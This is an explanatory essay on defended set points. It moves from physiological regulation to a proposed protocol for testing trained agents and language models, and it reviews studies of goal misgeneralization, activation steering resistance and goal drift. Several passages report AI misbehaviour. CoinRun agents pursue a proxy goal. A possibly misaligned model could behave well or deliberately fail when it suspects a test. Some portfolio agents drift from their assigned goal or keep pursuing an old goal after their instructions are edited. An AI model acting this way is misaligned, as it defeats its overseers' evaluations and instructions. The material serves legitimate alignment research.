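Successful compensation also hides the change that caused it. Sontag (2017), in *Dynamic compensation, parameter identifiability, and equivariances*, points out that if insulin sensitivity no longer affects the glucose curve, nobody can work out the sensitivity from that curve. *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability of biological models* agrees that the original definition of dynamical compensation amounts to this, but replies that Karin and colleagues meant to describe how the body adapts, not a measurement problem. Both points are correct, and measuring insulin, which is the effort, along with glucose reveals the change in sensitivity.

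### Blood pressure where two curves cross

The best-known account of a precisely regulated level without a stored target concerns blood pressure. In the 1960s, the physiologist Arthur Guyton and the engineer Thomas Coleman added the intake and excretion of salt and water to models of the circulation. The *renal function curve* in these models shows how much salt the kidneys excrete at each blood pressure. Long-term pressure settles at the point on this curve where salt excretion equals salt intake.

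*Systemic and renal oxidative stress in the pathogenesis of hypertension* describes how the kidneys correct a rise in blood pressure. They excrete more salt and water, so the volume of fluid in the body falls, less blood returns to the heart, and the heart pumps less, which lowers the pressure. Fluid volume keeps changing as long as intake and excretion differ, so the correction continues until it is complete. Guyton therefore credited the kidneys with "infinite gain".

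Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kidneys excrete 150 units of salt a day at a pressure of 100, and 50 more for each point above that. If arteries outside the kidneys narrow and pressure jumps to 110, excretion rises to 650 units a day, then falls as pressure returns to exactly 100. But if salt intake doubles from 150 to 300, pressure settles at 103. If the curve were flatter, with each point of pressure adding only 10 units, pressure would settle at 115. The infinite gain therefore applies only to disturbances that change neither the salt intake nor the curve.

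Guyton's equations have the same form as those for the lake, with salt intake as the rain and the kidneys as the outlet. They also match those for the clockwork heater, if we count fluid volume as the effort that keeps pressure up. His account can therefore describe either a settling point or a defended level, depending on what we count as effort. Hormones and nerves also change how much salt the kidneys excrete at a given pressure, which would be active compensation on either reading.

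Critics accept that the intake and excretion curves cross but dispute what determines the pressure at which they cross. Intake and excretion must balance at any steady pressure, as *A computational analysis of the long-term regulation of arterial pressure* notes, so their balance cannot show that the kidneys control that pressure. The paper nevertheless describes long-term control by the kidneys as the dominant view.

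The main alternative to the kidney account is that the nervous system sets long-term pressure. *Neural set point for the control of arterial pressure* reviews experiments in which researchers disconnected the pressure sensors in animals' arteries. Pressure then fluctuated more, but its average rose for only a few days. Supporters of the kidney account took this as evidence that nerves do not determine long-term pressure. However, nerves can make the kidneys retain salt and water, and disconnecting the sensors leaves those nerves intact. *Blood pressure long term regulation* cites an argument by Osborn and colleagues that Guyton and Coleman's model overestimates the kidneys' importance, and that models with a larger role for the nervous system are possible. The two views are partly compatible, since nerves could hold the renal function curve in place.

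### What should count as a set point?

Some researchers reserve "set point" for a stored value. In Marken's model of a control system, a reference signal inside the organism specifies the desired state. A comparator subtracts the perceived state from this signal, and the difference drives the organism's actions. Others use the term for any level a system defends. Karin and colleagues speak of a glucose set point, although in their model it is only the glucose level at which two rates are equal.

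In *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control*, Risvoll, Thorsen and colleagues (2017) calculate set points from the rates of chemical reactions and, where integration is imperfect, let the set point vary with the load. For example, they describe the change in blood sodium with salt intake as a moving set point, not as a deviation from a fixed one. This describes the data well, but it makes the term "set point" less useful for distinguishing a defended level from a settling point, because the supposed target moves with the disturbance.

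In research on body temperature, much of the dispute is about words. Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, rejects the idea of a central controller that compares body temperature with a target. Romanovsky describes separate circuits for shivering, sweating and other responses, each activated by a particular combination of skin and core temperatures, and wants to replace "set point" with "balance point". Mitchell and colleagues also describe independent circuits and reject a single target, but they keep the term "set-point" for the temperature at which each response begins.

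Fitzgerald and Bean (2018) raise a more substantial challenge in *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*. They reason that if each person has a calcium set point, people with higher set points must have more parathyroid hormone to keep their calcium higher, so calcium and the hormone should rise together across a population. People with higher glucose should have less insulin, because insulin lowers glucose. Fitzgerald and Bean collected ten correlations from five studies, and all ten had the opposite sign from the one expected if set points exist, although two were not statistically significant. They conclude that calcium and glucose have only "equilibrium points".

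As an analogy, they describe a radiator with four heating elements, which come on below 22, 20, 18 and 16 degrees respectively. The radiator has no thermostat set to a desired temperature, and the room settles at the temperature where heat gain matches heat loss. Leakier houses end up colder and use more energy, which is the same kind of correlation as in the blood data.

But an ordinary proportional thermostat can produce that correlation too. With the dial at 20 in both houses, the leakier one will be colder and use more heat. If we smooth out its steps, the radiator behaves like a proportional thermostat with its dial at 23, adding half an element's heat for each degree below that. Conversely, a town of clockwork heaters with different motor speeds would show the correlation that Fitzgerald and Bean expect from set points, although none stores a target. Their results are evidence against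 perfect regulation in which people differ mainly in their targets, but they do not show whether a target is stored.

### Editing one signal

The two views seem to predict different results when someone changes a signal inside the system. If the body stores a target, changing that one signal should move the defended level. The table shows where the room with integral control and a dial and the room with the clockwork heater would each settle.

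| Change | Dial at 20, *K* = 0.1 | Clockwork heater, *p* = 2, *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature falls to −10 | 20 | 20 |
| Dial setting or motor speed rises by 10% | 22 | 22 |
| Temperature has twice the effect on the sensor | 10 | 10 |
| An amplifier doubles the response to the error | 20, reached sooner | No separate error signal to amplify |

Moving the level by changing one signal therefore doesn't show that the system stores a target, because changing the motor speed moves the level just as well as turning the dial. The rooms differ only in the last row. The room with the dial has a separate error signal, so an engineer who finds that signal can strengthen the response to an error without moving the level.

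It is easier to test whether several responses share one target. If shivering, sweating and the search for warmth all depend on a single stored temperature, changing that temperature should shift all three thresholds by the same amount. A treatment that moved only the threshold for sweating would count against a shared target. Finding that the responses change together is weaker evidence for one. Fever makes people both shiver and look for warmth, but a chemical that acted on several independent circuits could do the same.

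To show that a system stores its target, researchers have to look inside it for a signal that stays constant while the load and the level vary, and for a part that subtracts the sensed level from that signal. They also have to show that changing the signal alone moves the level. An engineer can do all this with a car's cruise control. People who agree on how the clockwork heater works could still disagree about whether to call its motor speed the reference and its valve the comparator. For body fat, nobody has found such a signal, but the tube-fed rats still defended a level, eating more after losing fat and less after gaining it.

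## How can these tests be run on a trained agent?

Most trained agents have no dial. They are usually trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and a training algorithm makes the ones that led to reward more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Such an agent might keep its energy near 20 units even though no weight equals 20, just as the clockwork heater kept its room at 20 degrees. Researchers therefore have to disturb the agent and measure its response, as they did with rats.

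An agent is a better test subject than a rat in several ways. Researchers can make a thousand copies of it, start them all in the same state, and remove exactly 8 units of energy without drugs or surgery. They also know the leak rate because it is set in the simulator. However, developers usually stop updating the weights after training. An agent with a *frozen policy* can still react to what it observes, as a thermostat can, but the results no longer change its weights.

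### A stock that drains

Imagine an agent that loses a fraction *a* of its energy stock *x* at every step and gathers an amount *u*:

next stock = *x* − *ax* + *u*

During training, *a* is 0.1. One agent gathers 2 units per step whatever its stock, so its stock rests at 2/0.1 = 20. Another is a regulator with a gain of 0.9 and a target of 22.2, so it gathers 0.9 × (22.2 − *x*) units per step. Its stock also rests at 20, where it gathers 2 units per step.

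When researchers double the leak rate to 0.2, the stock of the agent with the habit falls to 10. The regulator's stock falls only to about 18.2, because the regulator now gathers 3.6 units per step.

A limit on gathering can hide this difference. If the regulator can gather at most 3 units per step, its stock falls to 3/0.2 = 15 at a leak rate of 0.2 and to 10 at a leak rate of 0.3, the same levels that always gathering 3 would produce. A regulator at its limit therefore looks like a settling point. Making the environment easier reveals the difference, because the regulator can still reduce its gathering. At a leak rate of 0.05, it cuts its gathering to about 1.1 and holds 21.1 units, while the agent with the habit ends up with 40.

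It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and take an agent that ignores its stock for a regulator. Suppose an agent can see the leak rate, for example as the colour of the sky, and always gathers 20 times that rate. It holds 20 units at every leak rate, which is better than the regulator manages, and its effort rises and falls as a regulator's should. But if somebody steals 8 units, it goes on gathering 2 per step, and its stock recovers slowly, only because a smaller stock loses less. The regulator gathers 9.2 units in the first step, which restores its whole stock.

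The table gives the resting stock at three leak rates, with the amount gathered per step in brackets. The last column shows how much each agent gathers in the first step after the theft.

| Agent | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.05 | After losing 8 units at *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 20 (2) | 10 (2) | 40 (2) | 2 |
| Sky-watcher | 20 (2) | 20 (4) | 20 (1) | 2 |
| Regulator | 20 (2) | 18.2 (3.6) | 21.1 (1.1) | 9.2 |
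| Regulator capped at 3 | 20 (2) | 15 (3) | 21.1 (1.1) | 3 |

The procedure needs several kinds of disturbance. The sky-watcher ignores its stock, but only the theft shows this. Doubling the leak rate gives four different results, and from those alone the sky-watcher would look like the best regulator.

### The protocol

1. Name the variable that the agent might be defending, and decide what will count as effort, such as units gathered, distance walked or computing time.
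2. Measure the level and the effort in the training environment. Start some copies well above the usual level and some well below it.
3. Work out what passive rivals would do.
4. Change one environmental parameter, leave everything else alone, wait for the variable to settle, and measure both level and effort.
5. Add to the variable or take from it, by small and large amounts.
6. Block the agent's usual route to the resource.
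7. Alter what the agent observes about the variable without changing the variable itself.
8. Lower the limit on effort, then raise it.

The simplest passive rival replays the agent's actions from the training environment. This soon fails in a world with obstacles, because an agent that arrives one step late may spend the rest of the run walking into a wall. A fixed habit, such as gathering at the average rate from training, avoids this problem but leaves out the agent's reactions to nearby food.

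The best comparison is often a copy of the agent with its stock reading fixed at 20. The copy can still walk round walls and pick up food, but it cannot respond to its stock. At a leak rate of 0.2, a copy of the regulator would gather 2 units per step, and its stock would fall to 10. The stock reading accounts for the difference between this and the intact regulator's 18.2. A sky-watcher with a fixed reading would stay at 20.

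Researchers can also make the reading false instead of holding it constant, as with the candle under the thermostat. If the regulator's gauge reads 2 units too high, its true stock settles at 18.2 when the leak rate is 0.1. An agent that does not react to a false gauge may still sense its stock in another way. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a predator–prey environment in which low energy makes an agent's movements weaker or less predictable, so an agent there might detect low energy from the change in its movements.

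In that environment, catching prey restores energy but earns no direct reward. The proposed measures of level and effort include the agent's average energy, the energy at which it starts to move steadily towards prey, and the time it takes to recover from its lowest energy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* also recommends comparing moving prey with stationary food, because an agent might follow prey for reasons unrelated to energy, such as a reward for seeing new things.

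Researchers can test an agent by blocking its route, as in William James's comparison of Romeo with the iron filings. If they close the nearest food patch, an agent with a fixed habit may stand in front of it until it starves, whereas a regulator may go to another patch. But a regulator with frozen weights could also starve if it never learned the way to the other patch. Researchers can start some copies of the agent beside that patch to see whether they can use it at all.

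Researchers can test an agent many more times than an animal, so they can detect much weaker regulation in agents. An agent with a gain of 0.01 and a target of 220 also holds 20 units in training. At a leak rate of 0.2 it holds 10.5, only half a unit more than the agent with the habit. If the stock varies by about 3 units from run to run, ten runs are too few to detect the difference. A thousand runs are enough, because their average is accurate to about 0.1 units.

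### What if the agent's actions worked differently?

Throughout these tests, the regulator follows the same rule and only its inputs change. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a more demanding test. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

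Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it chooses left.

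A mouse that always turned right out of habit would do equally well. To find out which kind of mouse this is, researchers could put the cheese mostly on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that adapts to get the cheese should switch to choosing left after either change alone, but choose right again after both.

The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish lasting changes, which the mouse can discover over many trials, from changes within a single trial, which come too late for it to adapt.

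Another test separates ends from means. Suppose the cheese appears or fails to appear regardless of where the mouse stands. If the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Researchers could run the same test on the stock-keeping agent by retraining it in a world where energy no longer affects its movements or its reward. If the agent stops maintaining its stock, it had been doing so only as a means to something else.

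A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on as the room gets colder. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat trained policies the same way. Most would change only if someone retrained them in the altered environment, so a frozen policy is generally not an agent by this definition, while the training process that produced it is.

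The stock-keeping regulator would also fail. If gathering destroyed energy instead of adding it, the regulator would gather more as its stock fell and soon run out. The agent with the habit would also run out, but more slowly. So with frozen weights, reversing an action's effect does not separate a regulator from a habit. A system can defend a level without being an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, and changing the leak rate is the better test of whether it defends one.

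Some frozen policies could pass, because a network with memory may detect during a run that gathering has become harmful and stop. Researchers should report whether the agent could still learn during the test. *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference* (2024) simulated an agent in a world where food and satiety changed at different rates. Its survival time differed greatly depending on whether learning was on. In one run with learning on, an agent that planned three steps ahead survived to the end.

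The answer also depends on which variables researchers record. If they leave out the agent's real goal, Kenton and colleagues' method will label the recorded causes of that goal as goals. For example, researchers who measured how much an agent gathered but not how much it had in stock could conclude that gathering was its goal.

### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found out what trained agents were pursuing by changing their environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they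 generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event, so no amount of observation there could have distinguished an agent pursuing the coin from one pursuing the end. Similarly, the two rooms at 18 degrees could not be told apart before the weather changed.

Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible, which serves the same purpose as the copy with the fixed stock reading. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why such a comparison is needed. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may have come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

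An agent that runs to the end of a level could be heading for the wall there or just going right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so anyone who relied on those internal estimates would have misidentified the agent's target.

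In another of their experiments, the stock was the number of keys an agent carried. Each chest the agent opened used up a key and earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent presumably spent most keys soon after finding them. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. The stock had probably stayed low in training because there were so many chests to open. Someone who had watched only the training levels might have thought instead that the agent preferred to carry few keys.

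In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues also calculated the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal. They compared how likely its path would be if it were heading for a particular square with how likely the path would be if it were following a policy with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 for an agent that kept going to the place where its goal had been during training, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck after its starting position changed. The method is hard to apply to larger environments because researchers have to list the possible goals in advance and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

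What an agent learns to pursue depends on how varied its training was. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper by Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within only the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to later find coins anywhere.

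### Low skill or low target?

The CoinRun agents were clearly able to reach the coin. In other cases, an agent may let a variable drift because it cannot do any better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing an agent's performance with what its own abilities would permit:

(actual − random) / (best possible with the agent's abilities − random)

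Separate, simpler tasks give an estimate of the agent's abilities. For example, before an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from blocks of uncertain height, it is given the single task of measuring one block. A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, even if the result was poor.

The same calculation works for the stock. Suppose an agent acting at random holds 4 units at a leak rate of 0.2, and every extra unit up to 20 counts as an improvement. An agent that can gather at most 3 units per step can hold at most 15. If it holds 15, its score is (15 − 4)/(15 − 4) = 1. If a separate test shows that it can gather 4 units per step, it could have held 20, and its score is (15 − 4)/(20 − 4), or about 0.69. Lack of skill does not explain that shortfall, so the agent may have a lower target or a weak gain, or its policy may limit gathering because gathering has a downside.

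This approach assumes that the agent can see how the simpler tasks fit into the larger one, and that it tries at least as hard on the simpler tasks. Everitt and colleagues gauge effort by counting how many times a model measures a block, but they warn that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. So a lot of activity is evidence of regulation only if it varies with the error.

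A new environment may also confuse an agent for reasons unrelated to the variable. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) check for this by mirroring or rotating the agent's map, or by swapping the start and the goal. These changes alter what the agent sees but not the length of the best route. If rotating the map alone made an agent's stock fall, a similar fall after a change in the leak rate would be weak evidence about its target.

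Language models may also suspect that they are being tested. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with misaligned goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when doing so serves those goals. Researchers could drain the resource unannounced during ordinary work, as in the drug trials in which patients lost glucose without feeling it. They could also run the same push with and without obvious signs of a test. Different responses would suggest that the signs matter, but if the responses match, the model may still have noticed something subtler in both versions.

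### How far behaviour can identify a goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out an agent's rewards from its actions. Even a perfect record of behaviour in one environment usually fits many goals. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that part of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which action is best. The serious ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few environments, and further experiments can remove it.

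In one example, an agent on a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may be seeking only *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square *y* on the way. Rearranging the walls shows that *y* attracts it too. Another arrangement shows that it prefers *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away.

If researchers could design any environment, they would need only about 21 to estimate the rewards of 100 squares to within 1% of their range, because one environment can test many squares at once. They would first have the agent choose between pairs of squares, halving the number of candidates for the most rewarding square each round, and find the least rewarding square in a similar way. They would then let the agent choose between each remaining square and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst square, adjusting the odds until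 the agent's choice switched.

The result assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. The CoinRun agents show that this assumption is unsafe for a frozen policy, and Arghal and colleagues doubt that the necessary assumptions hold for language models.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an agent's behaviour in known environments predicts its behaviour in a new one. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world and chooses whatever that model predicts will work best. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Two internal models give the same predictions for every patient the AI has seen, but different predictions for patients whose blood pressure is fixed by another drug. In the first model, A would work for 20%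 of those patients and B for 80%. In the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The AI's record doesn't show which model it has, so nobody can predict which treatment it would choose for them.

Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in more environments narrows the range of possible behaviour. The range widens if the agent may be pursuing something merely correlated with the recorded reward. If observers know that something will change but not how, they cannot rule out any action.

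Running the agent in the changed environment removes the need to predict what it does there, but it may still behave unexpectedly in the next environment. Suppose two regulators have the same gain and target, but one can gather at most 4 units per step. They behave identically at leak rates of 0.1 and 0.2, but at 0.3 the capped one holds 13.3 units and the other holds 16.7. A claim that an agent defends a level should therefore state the range of conditions tested.

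### Agents with a known set point

Before testing an agent whose target is unknown, researchers should try the protocol on agents for which they know the answer. A hand-written regulator can serve as a positive control and a hand-written habit as a negative one. The testers should not know which is which. Hand-written agents are much tidier than trained ones, so researchers also need a control that learned its behaviour.

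Homeostatic reinforcement learning, introduced by Keramati and Gutkin, could supply a trained agent for these tests. The agent earns a reward for each step that brings its internal state closer to a set point. With a set point of 20, it earns 3 points for going from 12 to 15 and loses 3 for going from 20 to 23. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, 100,000 simulated agents started 30 units from their set point. Their average converged on it over 1,500 trials, but at least one agent strayed as far as 61 units away, so a single run could be very misleading.

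In the original theory, the internal state did not change unless the agent acted, so there was no leak rate to alter and an agent at its set point could rest for ever. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) added an internal state that keeps changing while the agent does nothing. A later version, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), gave an agent set points of 1 and 2 for two resources. The agent has to walk or run to the resources, and it gets tired.

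This agent is especially useful as a control because it observes how far each resource is from its set point, not the level itself. Researchers can imitate a change of target by adding a constant to that signal. Doubling the signal amplifies the error without moving the target, which was impossible with the clockwork heater.

Large pushes need care in such agents. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes them as having a vulnerable body, meaning that the worse their internal state gets, the harder it is to restore. Suppose the stock-keeping regulator can gather at most 18% of its current stock per step. It can offset a leak rate of 0.1, but at 0.2 its stock eventually shrinks by 2% per step until nothing is left. Someone who saw only the collapse might conclude that the agent had never regulated its stock.

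A set point in the reward also may not produce a set point in the policy. The CoinRun agents were rewarded only for collecting coins, but they learned to run right. A homeostatic agent might learn a feeding routine that keeps its energy at the set point only in the training environment. The protocol would then correctly find a settling point. The hand-written regulator is still necessary because it certainly has a defended level, so it shows whether the protocol can detect one.

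Finally, the level that an agent holds can differ from its target. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes a simulated agent with an energy target of 0.7. The version that could learn held its energy at about 111% of the target, or 0.78, so an accurate measurement of its energy would not give the target. To find the target, researchers could try the method that worked for hoarding rats, with eating as the measure of effort.

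## What have experiments on trained models found?

Several research groups have perturbed language models, changed their environments or retrained them. Most were studying the models' reliability rather than testing for a defended set point, but their experiments include parts of the protocol.

### A hidden push inside the model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. In *activation steering*, researchers add a fixed pattern to the activations at every token, which pulls the text towards a topic the prompt doesn't mention. The steering is a sustained push, and the regulated variable is how well the answer keeps to the question.

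McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models during answers to 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or organize a closet. They steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They chose features unrelated to the question and adjusted the strength of each, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the first attempt at an answer. A separate model scored the attempts and counted a new one whenever the answer openly started over.

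Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five, started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of the answers, it started over and its last attempt scored higher than its first. The smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, said that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75, and was not higher partly because the second attempt included an irrelevant law of optics.

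Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Those answers came from several models, but if even a fifth were from Llama-3.3-70B, a restart rate of 7.4% would have produced more than a hundred restarts. The restarts are therefore a response to steering, and they happen while the steering continues, which is some evidence of active compensation.

The compensation is weak, though. Unsteered answers scored about 91 on average, and steered first attempts scored about 26. Even if every successful restart had raised a score from 0 to 91, the average would have risen by only 3.5 points, or about 5% of the drop caused by steering.

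The model may also resist without saying so. Its first attempts would then stay closer to the question, and the calibration would have used stronger steering to bring their scores down to 30. The method therefore counts only what happens after an open restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader score that included silent recovery, but dropped it because it counted many answers as recoveries when a human rater saw little recovery in them.

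They also compared ten steering strengths, with about 226 answers at each. Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength and became rarer above it, where the text turned repetitive. A heater at its limit keeps running at full power, whereas here the attempts at correction dropped off. The peak restart rate was 2.7%, or about six answers, so the exact strength at which restarts peak is uncertain.

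### What triggers a restart?

McKenzie and colleagues tested what the model was reacting to by copying the first 500 to 2,000 characters of its steered, off-topic answers and letting it continue them without steering. It started over in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. When the steering stayed on throughout, the model started over in only 2 to 3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Part of the gap in restart rates arises because the experiment left out questions where the steered model had corrected itself early.

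McKenzie and colleagues conclude that off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so there is no need to assume that the model monitors its internal state. This is still consistent with regulation, since a thermostat also responds to the temperature and not to the open window that lowered it. The copied text changes what the system senses without any steering, like the candle under the thermostat. The lower success rate under steering suggests that steering disturbs the regulator as well as the variable it regulates.

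After a restart, the model might stay on topic only because it is continuing text that is already on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 successful restarts, using a different relevance score.

| Steered text that they scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after it corrected itself | 54.5 |

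The on-topic passage raised the score by 21.8 points and the model's own correction by 45.8, so continuing on-topic text explains roughly half of the recovery. The rest might arise because the correction's wording is a stronger cue than an ordinary passage, or because the act of correcting engages other parts of the model. Selection might also contribute, because the 447 cases included only restarts that had worked, whereas the continuations of the on-topic passages included both good and bad ones. Including failed restarts would have made the comparison fairer.

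McKenzie and colleagues also disabled part of the mechanism. They identified 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether an answer was paired with the right or wrong question. Switching these off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while first attempts scored about the same as before. Switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce restarts. The 26 features therefore contribute to the response, but about three quarters of restarts still happened with them switched off.

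The check on 20 new questions was less convincing. McKenzie and colleagues describe a reduction of 30 to 45%, but with all 26 features off, successful restarts fell only from 5.0% to 3.8% of answers, or by about a quarter. With about 240 answers in each condition, that is twelve restarts against nine, which could easily be chance.

When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose to 31.7% and successful restarts to 14.8%. About half of the restarts still worked, so the instruction made the model restart more often but didn't make each restart more likely to succeed. Nobody has yet changed the target in this experiment. Researchers could change the question halfway through a steered answer and see whether restarts then lead to the new topic.

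### Rotated maps and useless keys

Arghal and colleagues changed the task instead of steering the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text maps of grids and asked it to walk to a goal one step at a time. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide, and some were empty while others were maze-like.

Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to how well the agent moved. An agent that had only learned to go right, like those in CoinRun, would have failed this test. But larger grids and more walls reduced the share of optimal moves.

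The agent was also drawn to a key it did not need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Measuring how much of this preference is due to the key would require knowing how often the agent takes the same route without a key, which may not be half the time. The agent reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4% against 75.5%), but this difference could be due to chance because there were only about a hundred pairs of runs.

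These results are better evidence of what the agent pursues than of whether it defends a level. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal, so it never has to hold anything steady. The scores also measure how good its moves are, not how much work it does to choose them. Since GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it moves, researchers could count the tokens it uses. If it reasoned longer in mazes, and capping its reasoning lowered its accuracy more there, that would be evidence that the extra effort was protecting its performance.

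### Holding a portfolio under pressure

An investment portfolio is closer to a level that an agent has to maintain. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a fictional fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. Each quarter, the agent could buy and sell stocks that served one goal or the other. Emails and news articles contained arguments for the opposite goal but no orders to change course. A drift score from 0 to 1 measured how much less of the available money the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal than it did in a run without this pressure.

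After 30 quarters, agents with a plain instruction to maximize profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Agents told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The two versions used different messages, which may not have pushed the agents equally hard. A firmer instruction to pursue one goal and ignore the other greatly reduced the drift.

An agent that shows no drift may be correcting its errors, or it may keep buying the same stocks only because it can see the record of its earlier purchases. Arike and colleagues therefore had agents pursue the opposite goal as a temporary step before returning to their main one. Drift grew with the time spent on the opposite goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Agents were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

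Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, so distance from the original instruction explained little of it. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's past responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such examples. The agents seemed to be imitating their own past behavior, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

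In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models released in 2025 but scored drift differently. Arike and colleagues had measured purchases as a running total, so an early mistake still counted after the agent had recovered. Menon and colleagues scored current holdings, so the drift score could return to zero. With the firm instruction, all the newer models stayed close to zero for 30 quarters.

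The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, which is like starting copies of an agent away from their usual level. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had looked just as steady under pressure, generally drifted further. Their earlier steadiness did not mean that they would return to the goal after being moved away from it.

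After a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten quarters. This is evidence of active compensation, because reaching zero required selling the old stocks. An agent can lower the score without correcting the existing portfolio if it invests new money in the right stocks. Suppose a fund has made 30 equal investments, all in the wrong stocks. An agent that puts the next ten into the right stocks and sells nothing lowers the score from 1 to 0.75. It would have bought the same stocks had the portfolio been perfect, so it is following a habit. Many models did roughly this when they took over after a change of goal, investing new money correctly but keeping the old stocks.

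Some of the leftover stocks may be due to misunderstood instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted when it was not told explicitly that existing holdings also had to serve the goal, and stopped drifting when it was.

Menon and colleagues also changed the target after the agent had maximized profits for 15 quarters. They rewrote its original instructions so that its goal was to minimize emissions, without sending a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. These agents have a stored target that anyone can read and edit, but editing it did not change what some of them pursued.

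The results also depend on the environment. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first while the messages argued for treating the sickest first. Most models that took over a badly ordered queue recovered well, including some that had failed with the portfolio.

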